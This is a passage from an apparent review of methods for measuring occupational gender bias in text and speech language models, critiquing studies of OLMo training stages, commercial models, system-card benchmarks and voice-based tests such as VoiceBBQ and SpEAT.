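|---|---|---|---|---|
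| Nurse | 90% | 9 | 96% | 27 |
| Teacher | 60% | 1.5 | 82% | 4.5 |
| Engineer | 20% | 0.25 | 43% | 0.75 |

Engineers are now close to an even split because the default gender has moved towards women. The stereotype is no weaker when measured in odds, since the odds for nurses are 36 times the odds for engineers in both models (9/0.25 and 27/0.75).

In percentage points, the spread did shrink, from 70 to 54. Percentages describe what readers encounter, and the newer model's stories do include more female engineers. However, no share can exceed 100 per cent, so a strong shift towards women narrows the gap whether or not the stereotype weakens. Odds have no upper limit, and they also suit the way language models work. If training adds a fixed amount to the model's internal score for "she" in every sentence, the odds of "she" over "he" rise by the same factor everywhere, as in the table.

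A score that combines the two quantities can hide the change. The average distance from an equal split is 27 percentage points in the older model and 28 in the newer one, although the average share of women rose from 57 to 74 per cent. Direct bias has the same weakness. The signed average that Smith and colleagues used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reflects only the default.

### What has to stay the same

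Comparing bias scores from two model generations requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test must measure the same thing in both models. Researchers can partly ensure this by using the same occupations, prompts, sampling settings, scoring model and real-world baseline for both.

The choice of occupations alone can create a trend. The older model in the example averages 75 per cent women on nurses and teachers, but 40 per cent on teachers and engineers. A change in the classifier that scores the answers can also create one. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 per cent of women as men and 5 per cent of men as women. A true share of 96 per cent women then appears as 91, and the odds drop from 24 to about 11. If the researcher switched to a perfect classifier for the next generation, the correction would look like a shift towards women.

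Researchers can't always choose a model's sampling settings. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) ran all 12 models in its audit at a temperature of 1, partly because the GPT-5 models accepted no other value.

Even if the researcher repeats the test exactly, a new tokeniser may split a name or pronoun differently, which affects any score based on the probability of a single token. Developers may also train the new model on a published benchmark, or on similar material, so a better score may reflect familiarity with the test.

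Many studies drop refusals and neutral answers, which can also distort a trend. Suppose an older model writes 100 stories about engineers, 80 about men and 20 about women. Its successor leaves the gender open in 70 stories and writes 15 about men and 15 about women. Among the gendered stories, the share about women rises from 20 to 50 per cent, even though the newer model wrote fewer stories about women.

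The model that answers a prompt is sometimes not the one being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts meant for Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the answer. The same prompts produced a refusal when sent through the API. Few questions about nurses and engineers are likely to trigger such a filter, but an evaluator who ignored the logs could attribute one model's answers to another.

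### Ten models with the same prompt

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, used the same prompt, occupations and scoring for ten models: Llama 3.2 3B, three sizes of Gemma 2, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four Gemini models. The prompt asked for the opening and setting of a story, including the full name of a main character with a given occupation. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, each in a new conversation. The researchers used software to infer the character's gender from the name, and its results matched human labels for 98.8 per cent of 3,000 stories.

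They compared the results with two baselines, the US workforce and a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed. These are the results for six of the models. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists of occupations have the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Male share compared with US workforce (percentage points) | Rank agreement with workforce | Rank agreement with human ratings |
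|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −19.0 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −20.0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −17.2 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −17.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −22.5 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −19.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

All ten models wrote fewer men than either baseline would predict. Women were at least 80 per cent of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men were in only five. Yet in every model the order of the occupations still resembled the human ratings, and did so more closely than it resembled the workforce. Part of that difference may arise because the official statistics combine "writer" and "author", which the ratings treat separately.

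A direct comparison of the two Flash models shows that the male share came three points closer to the workforce share from Gemini 1.5 to 2.0, while the rank agreement hardly changed. Rank agreement measures only the order of the shares, so 51, 50 and 49 per cent would rank the same as 90, 60 and 20. The pattern of the stereotypes therefore persisted, but their strength may have changed.

Chen and colleagues attribute the extra women to post-training because GPT-2 XL, which had none, made 82 per cent of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL is also much older than the other models and was trained on different data. Isolating the effect of post-training requires comparing the same model before and after it.

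### From the corpus to the tuned model

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models along with their training data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B and Dolma, the dataset of about three trillion tokens used to train it. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85 per cent.

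They then generated over three million texts from the base model, the version after instruction tuning, and the version after preference training. Their bias score is the distance between an occupation's share of women and one half, averaged over occupations, so it runs from 0 to 0.5:

| Occupations | Corpus | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
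| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The corpus and the final model have the same overall score, but the corpus mentions too few women and the final model writes too many in most occupations. The computing scores are consistent with the share of women rising from a small minority, through an even split, to a majority. Healthcare support started near an even split, so a similar rise made its score worse. The first row suggests, if it is read as a measure of stereotyping, that instruction tuning helped and preference training undid some of the gain, but it could equally reflect a default that moved steadily towards women.

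The tuning data doesn't obviously explain such a move. In the instruction-tuning data, 61 per cent of gendered words were male. The preference data also leaned male, but the imbalance was larger in the rejected answers (20.4 per cent) than in the accepted ones (12.8 per cent). Thaler and colleagues suggest that training the model away from the rejected answers may have pushed it towards women. This is plausible, because preference training works on the contrast between answers, but they did not test it by changing the data.

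The prompts also differed. The base model completed sentences such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", while the tuned versions answered questions. Within each model, the type of prompt and the sampling settings explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in the share of women. But no model received both completions and questions, so this result doesn't show how much switching between them matters.

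### Four training stages of OLMo 3

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 from the base model through instruction tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The researchers started with 284 occupations from lists by Bolukbasi and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues. The latter had used word embeddings to trace a century of stereotypes. The researchers removed entries that aren't ordinary jobs, such as "retiree" and "assassin", and titles that were rare in the instruction-tuning data. They chose 15 of the remaining 84, ranging from mechanic and carpenter to nurse and secretary.

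Each prompt asked for a story of up to 300 words about a person with one of these occupations, with or without a university education. The four versions wrote 19,200 stories at four temperatures. The prompt stated the character's gender for half of the stories. For the other 9,600, it left the gender open and told the model to fill in missing details. A separate language model classified the main character as male, female or neither. On the stories with a stated gender, the classifier chose the right label 90.5 per cent of the time and the opposite gender 5.5 per cent of the time.

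When the prompt did not specify gender, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.72 to 3.11), 2.77 times after preference training (1.65 to 4.65) and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning (2.14 to 4.62). At every stage, women were more common in the stories than in the 2025 US workforce for all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the gap grew with each stage.

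Occupation had a much larger effect. Compared with artists, the odds of a woman were 7.4 times as high for nurses, 0.23 times as high for engineers and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. The odds for nurses were therefore about 32 times those for engineers, close to the ratio in the invented example.

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that post-training made women more frequent across occupations while the base model's stereotypes persisted. The stories broadly support this, since carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. But the regression used to estimate the odds can't show whether the differences between occupations grew or shrank. It estimates one effect for each stage and one for each occupation, so the odds ratio between nurses and engineers has to be the same at all four stages. Testing for a change would require a separate effect for each occupation at each stage.

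The size of the first step is uncertain as well. The base model continued a text that began "I am thinking of someone who is a ...", while the three tuned versions were instructed to write the story. The factor of 2.31 therefore combines the effects of training and prompt wording. Between the first and last tuned versions, which shared a prompt, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 (3.14/2.31). The study compares each stage only with the base model, so it doesn't establish that this smaller rise is more than chance.

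Temperature had almost as large an effect as instruction tuning. According to the regression, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 would cut the odds of getting a woman by about 60 per cent. Comparing the base model at 0.2 with the instruction-tuned version at 1.0 would therefore have shown almost no difference.

Gadhia and colleagues used the distances between story embeddings to measure how much the content varied in stories with a stated gender. In the base model, stories about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied than stories about men. Post-training increased the variety of stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after instruction tuning and not significant at the later stages. Stories about men therefore became more varied than stories about women, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a change that counting women would miss. This reversal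 did not occur when the model chose the gender itself.

Stories about both genders also became less positive in tone after post-training, but the drop was smaller for women. On a separate measure of how favourably each story portrayed its character's social standing, women scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than men in the base model. This difference was small compared with the 2.15 between teachers and mechanics.

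### The audit of OLMo 3's training data

To explain the rise in female characters, the researchers examined the 2.1 million requests and answers used for instruction tuning. Female words such as "she" and "mother" occurred 2,412,130 times, 7.7 per cent more than male words (2,239,724), but most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern accounts for the rise.

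This doesn't rule out the data as the cause. The researchers labeled the gender of each occupation using only the users' requests, whereas instruction tuning usually trains a model to produce the answers. Stories about female engineers in the answers would not have been counted. The audit also left out the data for the two later stages. Some of the rise may come from the change of prompt.

The original OLMo base model wrote a smaller share of women than the US workforce contains, while the OLMo 3 base model wrote a larger share for nearly all of the 84 candidate occupations. The default gender balance may have changed between generations, before any post-training. But the difference could also come from the studies' methods, since they used different occupations, classifiers and prompts, and only the OLMo 3 prompt told the model to supply a gender. Running either study's test on both base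 models would separate these explanations.

### Commercial models up to GPT-5

For commercial models, researchers have to compare finished products. Cao and colleagues gave 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral the same request, for 20 "diverse user profiles" with a name, gender, occupation and other details. They collected 10,000 profiles from each model and measured the association between gender and occupation with Cramér's V:

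V = √(χ² / (n · min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the table of genders and occupations differs from what we would expect if the two were independent, n is the number of profiles, and k and r are the numbers of categories. V is 0 if every occupation has the same share of women, even if that share is 90 per cent, and 1 if occupation fully determines gender. V therefore measures the spread between occupations, not the model's default gender. The researchers divided V by a threshold for a large effect, so their scores can exceed 1.

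The scores were 0.995 for GPT-3.5, 0.803 for GPT-4, 0.939 for GPT-4o, 0.998 for GPT-4.1 and 1.066 for GPT-5. The association weakened from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then strengthened with each later model, so on this measure newer OpenAI models were not steadily less stereotyped.

V has limits as a measure of trends. In the example of nurses, teachers and engineers, with equal numbers of each, V falls from 0.58 to 0.51 although the odds ratio stays at 36. Like direct bias, V is the same for a stereotype and its reverse. Each model also chose its own occupations, so a generation that invents more nurses and mechanics could score higher than one that invents more teachers, even if both treat each occupation alike. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the answers into common categories, with human checks, but the mix of occupations can still differ between models.

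### Scores for the models of 2026

Developers' reports cover newer models but measure different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, gives results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a forced-choice test from 2021. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. Without further information, the correct answer is "unknown". A second version supplies the missing facts.

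Mythos 5.1 answered 100 per cent of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 99.9 per cent for Mythos 5. When the facts were available, Mythos 5.1 had an accuracy of 89.9 per cent and a bias score of −0.91 per cent, compared with 84.1 per cent and −1.84 per cent for Mythos 5. A negative score means the model was slightly more likely to answer "unknown" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

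These scores combine gender with age, race, disability and other attributes, and the card gives no separate figure for gender. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions is already 100 per cent, so they cannot measure further improvement. They also do not show what a model writes when it has to invent a person. GPT-4 answered questions of this kind almost perfectly but still paired women with the home. Anthropic updated its testing software before this release, which changed the results for earlier models, so only scores within the same card are comparable.

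OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that its safety evaluation scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change. The comparison figures for older models may also come from later versions released under the same names. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both list a "first-person fairness" evaluation. This kind of test concerns how a chatbot treats its users, for instance whether its answers change with the user's name, rather than which gender it gives a fictional engineer.

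The newest commercial models in the independent story and persona tests are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the tests include no Claude model. They provide no comparable scores for the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 generations, so they don't show whether the fall in male characters or the return of stereotyping in GPT-5 continues in those generations.

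## What changes when the input is audio

Unlike a written prompt, a spoken prompt needs a speaker, and the choice of speaker affects how a bias test is designed and what its score can show.

### No neutral voice

The typed prompt "My friend is a doctor" doesn't specify the friend's gender and needn't reveal anything about the writer. When someone says it aloud, most listeners will hear a man's or a woman's voice. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) notes that people automatically assign a gender to a voice. It defines a voice as ambiguous if either a single listener can't classify it with certainty or many listeners split evenly between male and female. If half the listeners confidently call a voice female and the other half male, it meets only the second criterion, and none of them hears it as neutral.

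Artificial gender-ambiguous voices can also sound unnatural. In *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices* (2022), listeners rated them as less natural than male-sounding voices. If a model responds differently to such a voice, the cause could be its unnatural sound rather than its ambiguous gender.

Removing gender from an ordinary voice is also difficult. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher, 2026) shifted the pitch of recordings to 144 hertz, between the male and female averages. Qwen3-Omni, an open speech language model, had named the speaker's gender with 99.9 per cent accuracy. After the shift, its accuracy was 66.2 per cent, still above chance, and its score on a general test of audio understanding had fallen from 75.0 to 69.3 per cent. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation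 in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) instead used voice conversion to make the speaker's voice gender-neutral, and the models' preference for male-oriented answers persisted. The researchers suspect that the speech encoder introduces the bias. But the preference would also persist if it came from the words or the model's default rather than the voice.

Another option is to alter the model. Al Ali and colleagues retrained speech encoders so that a classifier could no longer recover the speaker's gender from their output. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy at identifying gender then dropped to 54.5 per cent, but only because it had begun to default to "female", its answer for 95.5 per cent of the voices. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a model from Nvidia, declined to answer for 37.1 per cent of the voices but still correctly identified the speaker's gender in 80.8 per cent of the rest.

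Most studies compare female-sounding with male-sounding voices. A difference in the model's output shows that it treats the two groups differently, but without a neutral condition, it doesn't show which group gets the unusual treatment.

### Content cues and voice cues

Speech can indicate a speaker's gender through the words (a content cue) or the sound of the voice (a voice cue). Content cues include mentioning being pregnant or describing a job that people associate with women. In Spoken StereoSet, a forced-choice test, only the voice indicates the speaker's gender. One of the test's prompts, quoted in *Speak Your Mind* (2025), is "I started crying like a child", which a speaker of any gender could say.

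The speaker's voice and the content of their speech can give gender cues that agree or conflict. If a woman describes working in a nursery and the model calls her "she", the model could have used either cue. Having a man say the same words separates the two cues, so Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, crossed voices with stereotyped content.

In ordinary recordings, the speaker's gender is often mixed up with the content of the speech because women and men may talk about different things. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Zhe Liu, 2026) demonstrated the problem with simulated scores. Female voices asked 200 easy and 800 hard questions, and male voices asked 800 easy and 200 hard ones. Answers to easy questions scored 6 on average and answers to hard ones 5, regardless of the voice, so the expected averages were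 5.8 for men and 5.2 for women. The simulated scores gave a male-to-female ratio of 1.12, which looked like significant bias. When the analysis also accounted for the questions' content, the ratio was 1.00.

A researcher can change "she" to "he" in a text and leave everything else alone, but two speakers saying the same words also differ in age, accent, emotion and speed. The effect of gender can depend on these features. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, put the same questions to three speech models in six English accents. Answers to the male Eastern European voice scored 0.38 points higher for helpfulness, on a five-point scale, than answers to the female one. With US and southern British accents, answers to the female voice scored higher. A test in only one accent could therefore have found a gap in either direction. But each combination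 of accent and gender had only one speaker, so the 0.38 points may reflect a difference between two individuals.

### The speaker as the unit of analysis

A thousand clips of one woman contain a lot of information about how a model responds to her, but little about how it responds to women. The clips share her pitch, accent and habits of speech, so they are not independent observations of female voices. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent clips:

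n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of clips, m is the number per speaker, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between speakers. If ρ is 0.1, 2,000 clips from 100 speakers are equivalent to about 690 independent clips, but 2,000 clips from two speakers are equivalent to only about 20. Adding more clips from the same two speakers would hardly raise that number.

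Zhe Liu's results on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, show how much this matters. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, transcribed two test sets, and Liu compared its word error rates (the number of wrong, missing or added words as a percentage of the words spoken). A ratio below 1 means fewer errors for men:

| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 2,620 | 2,939 |
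| Speakers | 40 | 33 |
| Error rate, men | 3.21% | 6.89% |
| Error rate, women | 4.47% | 5.93% |
| 95% interval for the ratio, clips treated as independent | 0.66 to 0.79 | 1.09 to 1.24 |
| 95% interval for the ratio, allowing for speakers | 0.60 to 1.01 | 0.88 to 1.45 |

If the analysis treats clips as independent, the model is significantly worse for women in one set and for men in the other. Neither gap is significant once the analysis allows for differences between speakers. Liu concludes that speakers and sentences, not gender, largely explain the original gaps. That conclusion is too strong for the first set, where allowing for speakers moved the estimated ratio only from 0.72 to 0.78 and mainly widened the interval, so the data are compatible with either no gender gap or a large one.

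Significance tests can also account for the speaker. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota et al., 2026) used 7,442 clips from 91 actors. Its test uses random regrouping, like WEAT's, but shuffles the gender labels among actors instead of clips. With one male and one female voice, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5. With eight of each, there are 12,870 ways, so much smaller p-values are possible.

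### Synthetic voices and recordings

Synthetic speech makes it easy to produce every sentence in every voice, so the words match exactly. But a text-to-speech system may offer only a few voices, and they vary less than real people's do. Recordings contain that variety, but the words match only if everyone reads the same script, as the actors in Lin and colleagues' study did with 12 sentences in six emotions. Even then, read sentences differ from how people talk to an assistant.

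Voice cloning is a compromise between human recordings and ready-made synthetic voices. A system copies a real speaker's voice from a short recording and uses it to read any text. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested cloned voices of three real speakers and found much the same sensitivity to accent and answer order as with ready-made synthetic voices. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), three people recorded 100 mathematics questions that a synthetic voice had also read. GPT-4o mini's baseline score was 95.0 per cent with the synthetic voice and 95.7 per cent with the human voices, and Qwen2-Audio's was 47 and 49 per cent. Neither comparison tested gender bias, so they offer only limited reassurance about using synthetic voices to measure it.

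Researchers can check a synthetic voice in several ways before using it:

- **Are the words intelligible?** Wei and colleagues ran two speech recognisers on every clip and kept the lower error rate. About 91 per cent of the English clips had no errors, compared with 68 per cent of the Chinese and 69 per cent of the Korean ones. People then listened to a sample of the clips with errors and judged only 6 to 8 per cent of them seriously wrong, so most of the errors came from the recognisers. *Position: Towards Responsible Evaluation for Text-to-Speech* (2025) warns that such checks inherit the recognisers' own weaknesses with some groups of speakers.
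- **Does the voice suggest the intended gender?** A classifier can check this, although it inherits the binary labels of its training data.
- **Do the words change the voice?** A text-to-speech system may read a passage about childcare more softly than one about engines, which would add a voice cue to the content cue. Liu, Mitra and colleagues therefore compared pitch and classifier scores across passages within each voice. Neither of their two classifiers assigned the wrong gender to any of the 180 clips, and feminine passages did not sound systematically more feminine.
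- **Does it sound natural?** UTMOS, a widely used automatic rating, can mislead here. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, found that it gave lower scores to strong foreign accents even when the speaker was human.

### Transcribing first or hearing the audio

In a cascade, only the content cue reaches the text model, although the voice can still affect the output indirectly if the recogniser makes more mistakes with some speakers. A model that processes the audio itself can use both cues. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) found in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* that, among such models, those that were better at recognising a speaker's gender also stereotyped more strongly.

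Running the same clips with and without a transcription step helps to find the source of a voice effect. If a difference between male and female voices disappears when the system transcribes first, it probably came from the sound, and if it remains, transcription errors are a likely cause. Wei and colleagues made this comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model. Both gave more consistent answers across genders and accents when they transcribed the question before answering it.

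### VoiceBBQ

*VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) adapted BBQ, a forced-choice test about stereotypes, to test for bias from both the words and the speaker's voice. It used synthetic speech to present each of BBQ's 58,492 contexts in 16 voices, four for each combination of male or female and American or British, which produced 935,872 clips. The question and the three answers remained in writing. A gender classifier agreed with the intended gender for all of the female clips and 93 per cent of the male ones.

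To study content, the researchers averaged the results over the 16 voices and compared two speech models with the text models they were built on. The correlations are across BBQ's 11 categories, such as age, religion and gender identity. They show whether the same categories have the highest and lowest bias scores in both models:

| Speech model | Text model | Ambiguous contexts | Contexts that give the answer |
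|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen 7B | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-Audio largely inherits its text model's biases, while training on speech reshaped those of LLaMA-Omni. The correlations describe the pattern of bias across categories, not its amount. For example, the score for ambiguous questions about age was −0.27 in Qwen and −0.13 in Qwen2-Audio. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only 11 categories. Approximate 95 per cent intervals are −0.37 to 0.76 for the correlation of 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.85, so even these two intervals overlap.

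LLaMA-Omni may also have had trouble with the task. When the context gave the answer, LLaMA-Omni was right 53 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the category, while Llama 3.1 was right 63 to 91 per cent. Misunderstood questions could weaken the correlation even if the model's stereotypes stayed the same.

To study the voice, the researchers compared answers to the same item in male and female voices using McNemar's test. It ignores items whose outcome stays the same and checks whether the changes go mostly in one direction:

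χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of items that changed in each direction. If 100 items change one way and 100 the other, the result is zero, so the test can miss the effect of a voice that changes many answers about equally in both directions.

Only LLaMA-Omni showed significant effects. The speaker's gender mattered for questions about gender identity, race and socioeconomic status, and accent mattered for gender identity and socioeconomic status. On gender identity questions where the context gave the answer, LLaMA-Omni's bias score was −0.10 with female voices and −0.06 with male voices, while Qwen2-Audio's was −0.28 with both. All these scores are negative, which in BBQ's usual scoring means the answers lean against the stereotype, so they are better evidence of a difference between voices than of how stereotyped either model is.

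The published test statistics should be read with caution. Choi and colleagues label them as chi-square values, which would be significant at the 5 per cent level above 3.84. Yet a value of 88 is marked as significant and a value of 233 is not, so the numbers may be counts of changed answers. The test also treats items, not voices, as the unit of analysis, although eight voices per gender would have been enough for a test that shuffles the gender labels among voices.

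The voice affected LLaMA-Omni's answers more than Qwen2-Audio's, the opposite of what Choi and colleagues had expected from the models' designs. LLaMA-Omni connects a frozen speech encoder to the text model through a small adapter. "Frozen" means that the encoder's weights did not change when the rest of the system was trained on speech. Qwen2-Audio's developers trained the encoder along with the rest of the model. Choi and colleagues suggested that the frozen encoder passes on speaker characteristics unchanged, while joint training had made Qwen2-Audio less sensitive to them. This is possible, but the two models also have different text models and training data. A proper test would be to train one model twice, with and without a frozen encoder.

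Qwen2-Audio can also still detect gender from the voice. Al Ali and colleagues found that it named the speaker's gender correctly for 81.5 per cent of recordings, and in Lin and colleagues' open-ended tests its answers differed by speaker gender. In BBQ, the speaker only narrates contexts about other people, so a model may ignore the speaker's voice there but use it when the question is about the speaker.

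### Answer order

In forced-choice tests, models may also favour or avoid an answer because of its position in the list. *When Voice Matters* (Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely, 2025) tested Qwen2-Audio on 732 items from Spoken StereoSet, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation. With a simple prompt, the model avoided the first option whatever it contained, more strongly when the voice was female. The distribution of answers differed significantly between male and female voices at all five temperatures, but the differences were small (Cramér's V between 0.06 and 0.10) and the test used only six voices.

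Even a small interaction between voice and answer order can look like a gender stereotype. Suppose a model has no preference for the content of either answer but picks the first one 45 per cent of the time for male voices and 30 per cent for female voices. If the stereotyped answer always comes first, the model will seem 15 points more stereotyped for male voices. Presenting every item in both orders to every voice removes the gap, because the model then picks the stereotyped answer 50 per cent of the time for both. Shuffling the order a few times may leave an imbalance.

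Wei and colleagues found a similar interaction in questions that test knowledge rather than stereotypes. Across nine models, reversing the options affected the answers more than changing the speaker's gender or accent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, across seven accents in three languages, reversing the options lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points with the male voice and 3.5 points with the female voice. The drop was larger for the female voice in six of the seven accents. But the same two synthetic voices produced all seven accents, so the results for each accent are not independent evidence of a gender effect.

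## Association tests on the vectors of speech encoders

Association tests use a model's vectors rather than its answers, so answer order can't affect them. A speech encoder turns every recording into vectors, and researchers can apply the WEAT calculation to these much as they did to word embeddings. Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) introduced this method as the Speech Embedding Association Test (SpEAT) in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*. They tested 16 encoders, nine from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM families, which learn from audio alone, and seven from the Whisper family, which learns from audio and transcripts.

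### From recordings to an effect size

WEAT represents gender with words such as "she" and "he", while SpEAT uses recordings of women and men speaking. The researchers took recordings of 60 women and 60 men from the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same paragraph. All 120 were native English speakers born in the United States, and the two groups had similar ages.

The attributes are positive and negative valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). The clips for both came from the Morgan Emotional Speech Set, in which three female and three male actors read neutral sentences in a happy, sad, angry or calm voice. Ten listeners rated the valence of each clip. For each actor, the researchers took the ten clips rated highest and the ten rated lowest, which gave 60 positive and 60 negative clips. Every actor appears equally often in both sets, so the sets have the same gender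 balance.

An encoder produces one vector per layer for each short slice of audio, so a long clip has more vectors than a short one. SpEAT averages the vectors over time within each layer, then adds the layers' averages. Suppose a clip has two slices and the encoder has two layers. If the first layer gives (1, 0) and (3, 2), their average is (2, 1). If the second layer gives (0, 4) and (2, 2), their average is (1, 3). The clip's vector is the sum, (3, 4). Averaging across layers instead of adding would give the same cosines, because it changes only the vector's length.

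The rest of the test uses the WEAT formula, with the speakers as targets and the emotional clips as attributes. A positive effect size, d, means the women's recordings are relatively closer to pleasant speech.

### What the encoders showed

For 14 of the 16 encoders, d was positive. People had shown an association in the same direction on an audio version of the Implicit Association Test. Slaughter and colleagues also compared speakers by race, age, accent and disability, and compared human voices with synthetic ones. Across all six comparisons, 79 of 96 results were in the same direction as in people.

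The results from the 14 encoders are not independent, because all of them processed the same recordings and many had trained on similar audiobooks. The researchers matched the speakers' words and ages but not their tone. If the women in this sample happened to read the paragraph more cheerfully, the vectors from every encoder could reflect that difference.

Estimates of d are also more precise with more speakers. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the target recordings and recalculated d. The average standard error was 0.75 with two recordings per group, 0.33 with ten and 0.12 with 60. With two recordings, a measured d of 0.5 would be compatible with almost any true value from −1 to 2. The researchers didn't vary the number of actors, so this calculation doesn't show how much the result depends on those six people.

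In an appendix, the researchers repeated the gender test with the clips from the audio test on people, which are short phrases such as "candle holder". The average result was similar, but the 64 clips per gender came from only four voices, two of them synthetic. When the researchers ran the accent test with its original clips, which came from one American and one Korean speaker, the average result reversed direction.

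The pooling method had a large effect on the results. With the standard method, 82 per cent of the 96 results matched the direction found in people. Averaging over time but using only one layer gave 52 per cent for the first layer, 92 for the middle one and 73 for the last. These figures cover all six comparisons, not gender alone. Choosing the middle layer because it agrees best with people would be circular if the purpose is to find out whether encoders resemble people.

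### Whether the association reaches an emotion recogniser

Slaughter and colleagues then trained emotion recognisers on each encoder's vectors to predict the valence ratings of all 1,800 clips in the Morgan set. They ran these recognisers on the target recordings. In 66 of 96 tests (69 per cent), again across all six comparisons, the group favoured in the SpEAT test also received the more positive predictions.

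Agreement by chance would be higher than 50 per cent here, because SpEAT favoured the same groups in 82 per cent of tests. If the recognisers favoured those groups in 70 per cent of tests, the two measures would agree 63 per cent of the time even if they were unrelated (0.82 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.30). The recognisers had also learned what pleasant speech sounds like from the same six actors whose clips define valence in SpEAT.

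In a larger study, *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 recognisers on six emotion datasets, using 15 encoders and one set of classical sound features. SpEAT gave a positive d for all 15 encoders, from 0.29 to 1.77. The lowest score depended on pooling, as the encoder that scored 0.29 scored between 0.76 and 0.89 when the researchers weighted its layers as the recognisers did.

They then tested whether encoders with a larger d produced a larger gender gap in the task. For each emotion, they subtracted the recogniser's F1 score for men from its score for women, then compared the gaps for positive and negative emotions. With the Morgan clips and equal layer weights, the correlation between d and this measure ranged from −0.56 to 0.56, depending on the dataset.

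Lin, Wu and colleagues describe their results as showing low or no correlation. That understates the two extremes, since with 15 encoders a single correlation above about 0.51 or below about -0.51 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. But the extremes have opposite signs, so a developer couldn't use SpEAT to choose the encoder with the smaller gap.

They give two possible reasons why their results differ from those of Slaughter and colleagues. They trained their recognisers on at least 4,000 clips instead of 1,800, and they correlated the sizes of the two biases instead of checking whether the directions matched. The two studies also measured different outcomes. A recogniser that labels too many women's voices as happy will identify more of the happy women but mislabel others, so its F1 score may hardly change. The study is therefore good evidence against using SpEAT to predict gaps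 in accuracy, but weaker evidence about whether women's speech receives more positive predictions.

The recognisers' own training data seemed to matter more than the encoder. On a dataset of Mandarin podcasts, F1 scores were about 29 points higher for women on happiness and about 25 points lower on neutral speech, and the pattern was similar with every encoder. On English podcasts with the same emotion categories, both gaps were small. The gaps also tended to correlate with differences between women and men in how often each emotion occurred in the training data. For HuBERT, this correlation was 0.98 on a dataset of acted English speech and 0.42 on the English podcasts, though the first figure is based on only four emotions.

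### Pleasantness is not occupation

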